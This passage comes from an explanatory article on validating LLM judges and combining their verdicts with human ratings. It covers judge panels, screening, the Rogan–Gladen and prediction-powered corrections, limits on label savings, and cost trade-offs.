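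Judge 1 rates the same answers as defensible as the people do, but when it rates both defensible it always chooses "no", whereas three-quarters of the people in that position choose "yes". Judge 2 never rates both answers defensible, but its forced choices match the people's perfectly, so a standard validation would select it. That would be the wrong choice if the shop wanted to hold back any reply that a substantial minority could reasonably call inconsiderate, because half the people would accept "no" but Judge 2 would accept it only 20% of the time.

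Guerdan and colleagues propose letting people and judges select every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing how often each answer is selected. Another option is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. The evaluator then sets a cutoff that suits the decision, such as holding back a reply if at least 30% of people would accept "no". In an experiment with five commercial models judging whether comments were toxic, the usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one this approach selected. That result comes from a single dataset, and the size of the loss will vary. But asking for all reasonable answers takes little extra effort when a team is already collecting new ratings. It is hard to do afterwards, because a stored "yes" doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted "no".

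Disagreement can also come from groups with different views. Omar and colleagues tested judges on the safety of chatbot conversations, using raters from 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when compared with all raters together. Three of them failed when compared with Latinx raters alone, and the fourth passed in every group. A team that cares about a particular group of users therefore needs enough raters from that group to test the judge against them separately.

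### Can a panel of judges make up for missing people?

A team with few human raters might hope to replace several people with several model judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on questions that many people had already answered. In two of the three tasks, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the better of two explanations. If 70% of people choose one answer and 30% another, the judges' votes should ideally split the same way.

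The researchers measured the average squared distance, E, between the panel's split and the people's. A random group of m people would have an expected error of J/m, where J is the expected error of one person. Setting the two equal gives the number of people the panel is worth:

ν = J / E

| Task | People that 32 judges are worth | Estimated limit with unlimited similar judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.4 |
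| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Choice of explanation (αNLI) | 3.4 | 3.7 |

More judges barely help because they share many errors, and averaging can't correct those, just as with human raters. If v is the average variance of one judge's errors across questions and c is the average covariance between two judges' errors, the variance for a panel of m judges is

V = c + (v − c) / m

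The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but c stays the same. On the first set of sentence pairs, the reported figures imply that c is about 42% of v. Five judges therefore reduce the variance to 54% of a single judge's, and 32 judges reduce it to 44%. If their errors were independent, 32 judges would reduce it to 3%. Any tendency of the whole panel to favour one answer adds further error, which averaging does not remove.

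*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which counts only whether each judge is right or wrong. By that measure, the panel of 32 was also worth only about two independent votes. The exact number depends on the measure, but the panels are worth far fewer independent votes than they have judges. These tasks involve short texts and fixed categories, and nobody knows whether the numbers would be similar for judging the tone of a refund reply.

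Choosing judges that make different errors improves a panel a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate but less similar ones. This made the panels 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and brought their votes closer to people's votes.

A panel also needs human ratings to calibrate it. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple ways of combining the verdicts of up to seven judges, such as a weighted average, with a table that has a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 combinations, so a calibration set of 100 replies would have no examples of many of them. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. A panel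 may be worth two or three raters on some tasks, but a team can't know whether that is true for its own task until people have rated some of the outputs.

### Screening judges without expert labels

A team can still rule out some bad judges before any expert gets involved. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on different amounts of data and had five judges score their answers to 200 test scenarios on seven measures. Three of the judges ran on local computers and two were commercial models. The procedure has six stages:

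1. Decide what to measure, and leave anything with a definite answer to code.
2. Look for missing, impossible or constant scores, and for answers that were cut off.
3. Check whether the local judges agree with the commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agree with each other.
4. Check whether any judge favours its own model family or the model that wrote the training data.
5. Check whether the choice between the two coaching models depends on the judge.
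6. Have experts grade answers without seeing the judges' scores, and compare.

The screening revealed two problems that the average scores did not show. Some answers from one of the two coaching models were incomplete, which partly explained its lower scores. One commercial judge also reported invented facts that no other judge found. Two of the three local judges passed stage 3 on six of the seven measures. Granite scored higher than the other coaching model in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but no measure separated the two models clearly enough to meet the rule for stage 5.

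The researchers didn't carry out stage 6, so nobody knows whether any of these scores reflect good dental advice. Another language model had written all the scenarios and model answers, and no expert had checked them. Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy, because the judges in the 32-model panel shared many errors. A small sample also makes it easier for a judge to pass stage 3, which keeps a judge unless there is evidence that it agrees less well than the commercial judges do. A small sample rarely provides that evidence. In the alternative annotator test, a small sample makes it harder for the judge to pass. A team could reasonably use the screening to reduce ten candidate judges to two, but not to approve either of them.

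When experts become available, one can use other models to choose which outputs they rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then rate the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for all the outputs. Compared with a random subset, this reduced the error in the estimated agreement between judge and people by 19% on average, or allowed about a third fewer human ratings for the same error. The method assumes that a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. It is useful for estimating a correlation from few human ratings, but the chosen subset is not the random sample that the alternative annotator test assumes.

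### When to test again

A validation result applies to one judge with one prompt, rating one kind of output. In experiments by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed on nine of 17 datasets with the majority verdict from three prompts, but on only five with a single prompt that included examples. Changing the prompt can therefore matter as much as changing the model. DeShong and colleagues warn that a chosen judge can be out of date within months, and suggest keeping a repeatable procedure instead of relying on a particular model.

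The judge can also become less accurate when the model under evaluation changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Retraining the judges on the newer models' answers raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The experiment covered only fine-tuned judges, so judges that are only prompted may hold up better or worse. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* agreed with people more closely on work done with Claude models than with GPT models, so switching suppliers could also affect a judge's accuracy.

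If the shop replaces its judge or edits the judge's prompt, it can test the new version on replies that people have already rated. If it replaces the support agent, people have to rate a fresh sample, because the old ratings describe the old agent's replies. The shop also shouldn't choose a judge prompt by trying many versions on its only set of rated replies, since the best score may be due to luck. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the judge on separate data, then testing it on a random sample with at least 30 human ratings for each condition and measure.

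## With few human labels, is a corrected model judge better than people alone?

A judge that passes these tests still makes errors, which distort any average score based on its verdicts. A team can use human labels to correct that average, or it can ignore the judge and average the human labels alone. The judge is usually worth including if the team picks the right correction, though the gain is often modest. If the system being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. All the corrections treat human labels as the truth, so they carry over any mistakes the raters make.

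### How errors distort an average

Suppose the shop tests a new support agent, and half of the agent's replies are good. The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge passes 4,500 of the 5,000 good ones and 1,500 of the 5,000 bad ones, so the agent scores 60%.

By the relation that Lee and colleagues give, this judge's expected pass rate is 0.6θ + 0.3, so the error again depends on θ, the true share of good replies:

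| True share of good replies | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

Judging more replies only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score. When Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 replies at a time, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values of θ.

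### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for a similar problem in medicine, where researchers want to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect screening test. It starts from the same relation. If q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and p the judge's pass rate, then p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

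θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the shop's new agent, that is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the other numbers. When J is 0.6, an error of three points in the pass rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate, and when J is near 0, the estimate is useless.

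In practice, the team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set. If people have labelled m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, and the judge has scored n others, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more outputs. The other two depend on the human labels, so more judge scores can't make up for a tiny calibration set.

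### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It takes the judge's average verdict over all the outputs and adds the average of the human verdict minus the judge's on the calibration set. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of the new agent's replies. The sample happens to be slightly better than the rest:

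| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 99 | 27 | 126 |
| Judge: fail | 11 | 63 | 74 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

People call 55% of these replies good and the judge passes 63%, so the mean gap is −8 points. Adding this gap to the judge's 60% pass rate over all the replies gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

This version trusts the judge completely once it has removed the average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a tuned version that adjusts how much the judge counts:

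estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. When judged outputs far outnumber labelled ones, variance is lowest when λ is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.64 for the numbers in the table. The judge passed 63% of the sample but only 60% of all the replies, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the replies as a whole. The tuned estimate therefore lowers the 55% from human labels by 0.64 × 3 points, to about 53%.

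Here are the four estimates, with the margin of error each method would have over many random samples of 200. The margins assume an unlimited number of judged replies.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 55% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 52% | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 53% | ±5.5 points |

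Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer here only because this invented sample reproduces the judge's error rates exactly. Over many samples it would be the least precise of the four methods, and the shop would do better to average the human labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that much of this order holds generally. With large random samples, Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than plain prediction-powered inference for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. Tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance of the three.

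They also tested the methods on votes from Arena, for three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. They used 10% of the votes in each pairing (41 to 49 votes) as the calibration set, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had widths of 0.76 to 0.96, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. The widths were 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain prediction-powered estimate and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one.

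This is strong evidence against Rogan–Gladen with so few labels, but it doesn't show that the judges helped. The same 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the standard formula. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so even the best correction could gain little from them.

### When the calibration set is unrepresentative

The comparison changes if the labelled outputs aren't a random sample of the outputs the team wants to score. Suppose the shop's staff have labelled only replies that drew complaints, and 25% of those were good, compared with 50% of all replies. If the judge's error rates are the same on these replies as on the others, it passes 45% of the replies that drew complaints and 60% of all replies.

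| Method | Calculation | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25 | 25% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 25 + 0.45 × (60 − 45) | 32% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 60 + (25 − 45) | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 | 50% |

Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to measure how often the judge is right about good replies and about bad ones, so the proportion of good replies in that set doesn't matter. The prediction-powered estimates need the average gap between human and judge scores to be the same in the calibration set as in the outputs being evaluated, and that gap changes with the proportion of good replies. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen. This matters because teams often label a calibration set once and keep it for months while the quality of new outputs changes.

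Rogan–Gladen's advantage disappears if the judge behaves differently on the labelled replies than on the rest. Suppose half of the labelled replies are good, as in the full set, but they are unusually easy to assess, so the judge's sensitivity on them is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.9. Rogan–Gladen then gives 59%, the plain prediction-powered estimate 57.5% and the tuned one 56%, while the labels alone give the correct 50%. Labelling replies that drew complaints could cause the opposite problem, since they may include many of the polite brush-offs that a judge tends to miss. If a judge treats long and short replies differently, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for each group and then combining the results.

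The error rates also depend on the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an imbalance between accepted and rejected examples in the prompt could inflate a system's reported accuracy but didn't lower it. Results also varied more between random draws of examples than between the conditions it tested. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging results over at least four draws. A team that changes the examples should measure the error rates again before correcting any scores.

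### One calibration set for two systems

If a judge's error rates are the same for all the systems a team compares, the team can measure those rates once and use Rogan–Gladen to correct every system's score, however many there are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead in points, with 95% intervals.

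| Method | Mathematics (true lead: 0.3) | Biology (true lead: 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set per model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, one set per model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

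Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration set made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected. In biology, the correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both. In mathematics, the two values of J were 0.52 and 0.40. That difference was not statistically clear, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. Checking that J looks similar for both systems is therefore necessary but not enough, especially when the systems are close.

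The tuned estimate got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to nearly the same overestimate, 13.7 points. With such weak judges, the tuned estimate relies mostly on the human labels, so the most likely cause is an unlucky sample of labelled questions. Prediction-powered inference also needs separate calibration sets. If a team shares one set between systems, λ must equal 1/J, and the formula becomes Rogan–Gladen.

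### When Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a lower variance than the average of the same human labels. They assumed the best case for the judge, with unlimited outputs to score and a large calibration set. Even if every human label is correct, the human average varies from sample to sample because people see only some of the outputs. With m labels, its variance is θ(1 − θ)/m.

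If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, Rogan–Gladen has the lower variance only when θ lies between

½ − √(½ − 1/[4(2q − 1)²]) and ½ + √(½ − 1/[4(2q − 1)²])

The expression under the square root is negative unless q is at least ½ + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854. A judge with lower error rates qualifies over a range of scores:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True scores at which Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone |
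|---|---|
| 0.80 | None |
| 0.854 | Only 50% |
| 0.90 | About 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | About 6% to 94% |

The range is centred on 50% because the human average is least precise there. If nearly all of a system's outputs are good, a small sample of labels gives a fairly precise average, which is harder for the corrected judge to improve on. The condition is more complicated when sensitivity and specificity differ, but the judge with values of 0.9 and 0.7 doesn't meet it at any score.

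To see whether real judges meet this condition, Lee and colleagues tested seven on Arena votes where one answer in each pair came from Alpaca-13B, an early chatbot. None met it, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini, which failed on the Arena votes, did meet the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions with human preferences. Whether a judge qualifies therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Noise in the Arena votes probably also lowered the judges' measured sensitivity and specificity.

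A correction can also hurt a ranking that was already nearly right. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their win rates on Arena, with 10% of the votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits of the votes, they counted how often each method put all six in the right order:

| Judge | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
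| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores had little bias that affected the order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. It helped once there were four times as many labels. (The raw scores did worse in the last row because fewer votes were left to test on.)

### The limit for any correction

Dorner and colleagues proved, under fairly broad assumptions, that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can use it to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that needs 1,000 labels without such a judge will need at least 500 with it, however many outputs the judge scores.

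The theorem assumes that every verdict is either "good" or "bad" and that people label a random sample. An "unbiased" method gives the right answer on average over many samples. The method here uses only the verdicts, so it can't predict from a question's content where the judge will go wrong. The judge's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the human labels, must be at least 50% and no higher than the system's true score. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the system's score makes the most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, as it is for a multiple-choice question without an answer key.

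Let ρ be the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, with each verdict counted as 1 for good and 0 for bad. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that n human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit as the number of judged outputs grows, so no other unbiased method can do better in that limit. Dorner and colleagues then found that ρ² never exceeds ½ for any combination of error rates that the assumptions allow, so n labels are worth at most 2n.

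An example with 100 answers shows why. Suppose a system gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the judge agrees with people on 90. The value of the labels depends on where the judge makes its 10 mistakes:

| Good answers it rejects | Bad answers it passes | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 180 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.39 | 164 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

If people rate 90 of 100 answers as good and the model judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100, then in the best case the judge catches all 10 bad answers but also rejects 10 good ones. A rejected answer is then equally likely to be good or bad, so people still have to check it. In the worst case, the judge passes everything and adds no information, although its agreement is still 90%. If both agreement and the system's score are x, the highest possible ρ² (the squared correlation between the judge's labels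 and people's) is 1 − 1/(2x), which approaches ½ only as both approach 100%.

### Savings in practice

The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they had leading models from 2024 mark each other's answers. Adding the judge was worth less than doubling the number of human labels, often far less, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the truth, the gain came close to a doubling for some models but never reached it. It fell short even when the judge was slightly more accurate than the system it judged.

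They also tried two ways of getting more information from the judge. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability that an answer was correct, rather than a yes or no, the savings grew but stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Splitting MMLU by subject could help if a judge that is weaker overall is stronger in some subjects. The savings exceeded a factor of two in only six of the 57 subjects with Claude judging GPT-4, and in one with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge.

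A method can do slightly better by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the calibration set to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then chooses the score and the error rates within those ranges that best explain all the verdicts. The limits stop a few odd labels from producing an absurd estimate. The squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods, and up to 30% lower than with the best alternative when the method also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 40% more labels. Both figures are the best results in the experiments, so a team should expect smaller gains. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

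The theorem also allows larger savings when the judge is better than the system. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the human labels can be worth up to four times as many labels used without the judge.

### Reconciling the two results

Lee and colleagues found that many judges make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, while Dorner and colleagues describe a method that, with the best λ, never does. Both are right, because they studied different corrections. With a random calibration set and unlimited judged outputs, one can write the variance of each as a multiple of V, the variance of the human labels alone:

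- Rogan–Gladen: V × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²
- Prediction-powered, tuned: V × (1 − ρ²)

The tuned estimate improves on the labels alone whenever ρ² is above zero, but Rogan–Gladen does so only when ρ² is above ½. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of good outputs directly. The tuned estimate starts from that direct estimate and gives the judge's evidence only as much weight as the correlation justifies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that λ approaches 0 as J does, so a useless judge gets no weight. In a real evaluation, the team has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which can reduce precision slightly.

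The formulas give the number of labels each method needs to match 100 labels used alone:

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True score | Agreement | ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 80% | 84% | 0.25 | 300 | 75 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 167 | 63 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 0.64 | 56 | 36 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0.39 | 156 | 61 |

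The first row is the shop's original judge. With Rogan–Gladen it would triple the labels the shop needs, but with the tuned estimate it would save a quarter of them. The last two rows are the same judge with the same agreement, and it saves nearly two-thirds of the labels for a mediocre agent and about two-fifths for a very good one.

If the shop can label a random sample of each agent's replies, it should use the tuned estimate. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad replies than the agent produces and the shop has evidence that the judge's error rates still apply.

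### Evaluating the strongest models

A new leading model is often better than any judge available to evaluate it. In that case, ρ² can't exceed ½ under the theorem's assumptions. The formulas above then imply that Rogan–Gladen can't do better than using the same random labels directly, and that the tuned estimate can at most halve the number of labels needed. The table of qualifying scores is consistent with this. A judge with error rates of 10% agrees with people 90% of the time but stops qualifying once the system's score passes 83%.

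Halving the labels is a real saving when experts are expensive, but the number needed can still be large. Suppose two models each score about 90%, and a team wants to know the gap between them to within two points. If it scores them on separate random samples, it needs about 1,700 labels per model. At a score of 90%, the highest ρ² that the theorem allows is 0.44, so even the best possible judge would reduce this only to about 960. (Whether that is worth the cost depends on the price of a label and of a verdict.)

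Leaving out the human labels is riskier still. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can be wrong about a system's score by up to 10 points in either direction. In the worst case, its raw scores can put two systems nearly 20 points apart in the wrong order. This worst case is rare, and errors unrelated to the system being judged don't change the order at all. But when Llama 3 70B's answers were used as the answer key to grade ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed a great deal, although 79% of those answers were correct. A model that outperforms the judge loses marks on the questions that only it gets right. On two-option questions, if several models are correct wherever the judge is, the judge's key ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

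Teams can avoid the limit by making the judge's task easier than the system's. A judge given the reference solution to a mathematics problem, or the right source document, may make far fewer mistakes than the system it evaluates, even if it is the weaker model. A specialised judge trained on many human verdicts could have the same advantage. Without such help, a team evaluating a leading model should plan for at least half as many human labels as it would need with no judge.

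## How do price and volume set the share of outputs that people should rate?

Every way of scoring outputs has a set-up cost and a price per judgment. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 for a model judgment. At those prices, judging 10,000 outputs costs $50,000 with people and $100 with a model. The $5 is low for expert work, since the experts who graded business answers for Arnal and colleagues needed about 50 minutes per answer. The $100 excludes the set-up cost of the rubric, tested prompt and calibration set that a model judge needs before anyone can rely on it.

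### Break-even volumes

Suppose the shop wants to know whether each reply states the right refund amount, which people, a judge and code can all check. People need almost no set-up. The judge needs $500 of work on its prompt and 200 calibration labels at $5 each, so $1,500 in all. An engineer charges $4,000 for a program that finds the amount in the reply and compares it with the payment record, and running it costs next to nothing. With these invented set-up costs, the totals are:

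| Replies | People | Judge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | $1,501 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $1,510 | $4,000 |
| 50,000 | $250,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $11,500 | $4,000 |

If two methods have set-up costs F₁ and F₂ and prices c₁ and c₂, they cost the same at n verdicts, where

n = (F₂ − F₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

The judge becomes cheaper than people after about 300 replies (1,500 / 4.99), and the program after 800. The program becomes cheaper than the judge only after 250,000 replies, which a shop that sends 50,000 a day reaches in five days. At lower volumes the program costs at most $2,500 more than the judge, so the choice between them should usually depend on accuracy.

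Some set-up costs recur, because every new support agent needs fresh calibration labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new system, which would cost $250 to $1,000 at $5 each. This cost is spread over only the replies scored before the agent next changes. A team that scores only 100 replies from each version of its agent could spend more on calibrating the judge than on having people rate all 100.

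These calculations assume that the shop wants a rating for every reply. If it only wants to know what share of its replies are good, people can rate a random sample. The sample size depends on the precision the shop wants, not on how many replies it sends. Rating 400 replies gives the share to within about five percentage points, whether the shop sent 50,000 replies last month or five million. Those ratings cost $2,000, so a model judge is worth using only if it reduces that cost.

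### The cheapest mix of people and judge

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to get the most precise average for a given budget. The judge scores every output in a sample, and people rate a randomly chosen share p of them. Plain prediction-powered inference then combines the two sets of scores. The best share is

p = √[(c_J / c_H) × E / (V − E)]

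- c_J is the price of one judge verdict, and c_H is the price of one human rating.
- E is the judge's mean squared error, the average of (human rating − judge's score)². If both give only 1 for good and 0 for bad, E is the share of outputs the judge gets wrong.
- V is the variance of the human ratings. For pass-or-fail ratings it is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share of good outputs, so it is 0.25 when half are good.

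People should rate everything if E is at least V × c_H / (c_H + c_J). With a cheap judge, that threshold is almost V. Giving every output the average score without reading any would produce a mean squared error of exactly V, so a judge with a larger error is worse than no judge at all.

The square root comes from a trade-off. With T judged outputs, the variance of the estimate is (V − E + E/p) / T and the cost is T × (c_J + p × c_H). Multiplying the two removes T, and only two terms of the product depend on p:

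p × c_H × (V − E) and c_J × E / p

The first term grows with p, the share of outputs that people rate, because human ratings cost money, while the second shrinks because with more ratings we can estimate the judge's error more accurately. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, so setting them equal gives the rule for choosing p.

The table below applies the rule at $5 per human rating and $0.01 per judge verdict, assuming half of the outputs are good. Each row gives the same precision as 400 human ratings alone, which cost $2,000.

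| Judge is wrong on | Share people rate | Judge verdicts | Human ratings | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 3,900 | 87 | $475 | 76% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 4,600 | 169 | $890 | 55% |
| 15% | 5.5% | 4,500 | 249 | $1,289 | 36% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 3,700 | 327 | $1,672 | 16% |
| 25% | 100% | 0 | 400 | $2,000 | 0% |

The shares are small because the judge scores thousands of outputs. People still rate 249 outputs when the judge is wrong on 15%. The rule assumes that there are always more outputs to judge. If a team with only 1,000 outputs applied the 5.5% share, it would collect 55 ratings and have a margin of error of about ten points.

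Once the judge is cheap, its accuracy affects the saving much more than the price of either the judge or the human raters. If the shop needed specialists at $50 per rating, the best share for the 15% judge would fall from 5.5% to 1.7%, but the saving would rise only from 36% to 39%. Even a free judge couldn't save more than 1 − E/V, which is 40% here. But if the judge cost $0.10 per verdict, people should rate 17% of outputs, and the saving would fall to 25%.

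The savings also depend on the agent's quality. If 90% of replies are good, V is only 0.09, so a judge that is wrong on 9% of them is useless under this rule. A judge that is wrong on 5% saves 76% on the mediocre agent but only 40% on the good one.

The last row of the table understates the possible saving because it uses the judge's verdicts without adjustment. Suppose the judge is right on 75% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, and half of all replies are good. Then 75% of the replies it passes are good, as are 25% of those it fails. If the shop replaces the judge's 1s and 0s with 0.75 and 0.25, E falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. People then need to rate 7.7% of the outputs, and the saving is 21%. The same adjustment raises the saving for the 15% judge from 36% to 44%. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled their judge's scores in a similar way, using data from related comparisons or an initial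 batch of labels.

### Judges that don't pay for themselves

Poor judges do make estimates less precise in practice. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), people rated about 10% of the outputs, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B acted as judge. On one set of answers, combining the judge's raw probabilities with the human ratings improved precision as much as collecting 2% more human ratings would have. On a set of answers about code, it reduced precision as much as losing 40% of the human ratings would have.

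*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how expensive a human label has to be before a model judge saves money. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the answer key was used in place of human labels. Only six of the 56 pairings of judge and system reduced the number of labels needed. For those six, the break-even price of a label ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 at the API prices of October 2026. At $5 per label, the judge would save money in five of the six. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed.

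The count of six is probably too low for a team that chooses its method well, because Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which needs more labels than the tuned prediction-powered estimate. But they also assumed that a team could label the ideal numbers of good and bad outputs without first having to find them, which favours the judge. Their results again show that agreement poorly predicts savings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5's score directly.

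### Human ratings for a fixed precision

A team often starts from the precision it needs rather than from a budget. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for that situation. Let n* be the number of human ratings the team would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human ratings, n, gives

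n = n* × N × (1 − R²) / (N − n* × R²)

To match 200 human ratings with a judge that explains 70% of their variance, a team needs:

| Model ratings | Human ratings | Cost at $0.01 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $1,000 |
| 400 | 93 | $469 |
| 1,000 | 70 | $360 |
| 2,000 | 65 | $345 |
| 20,000 | 61 | $505 |

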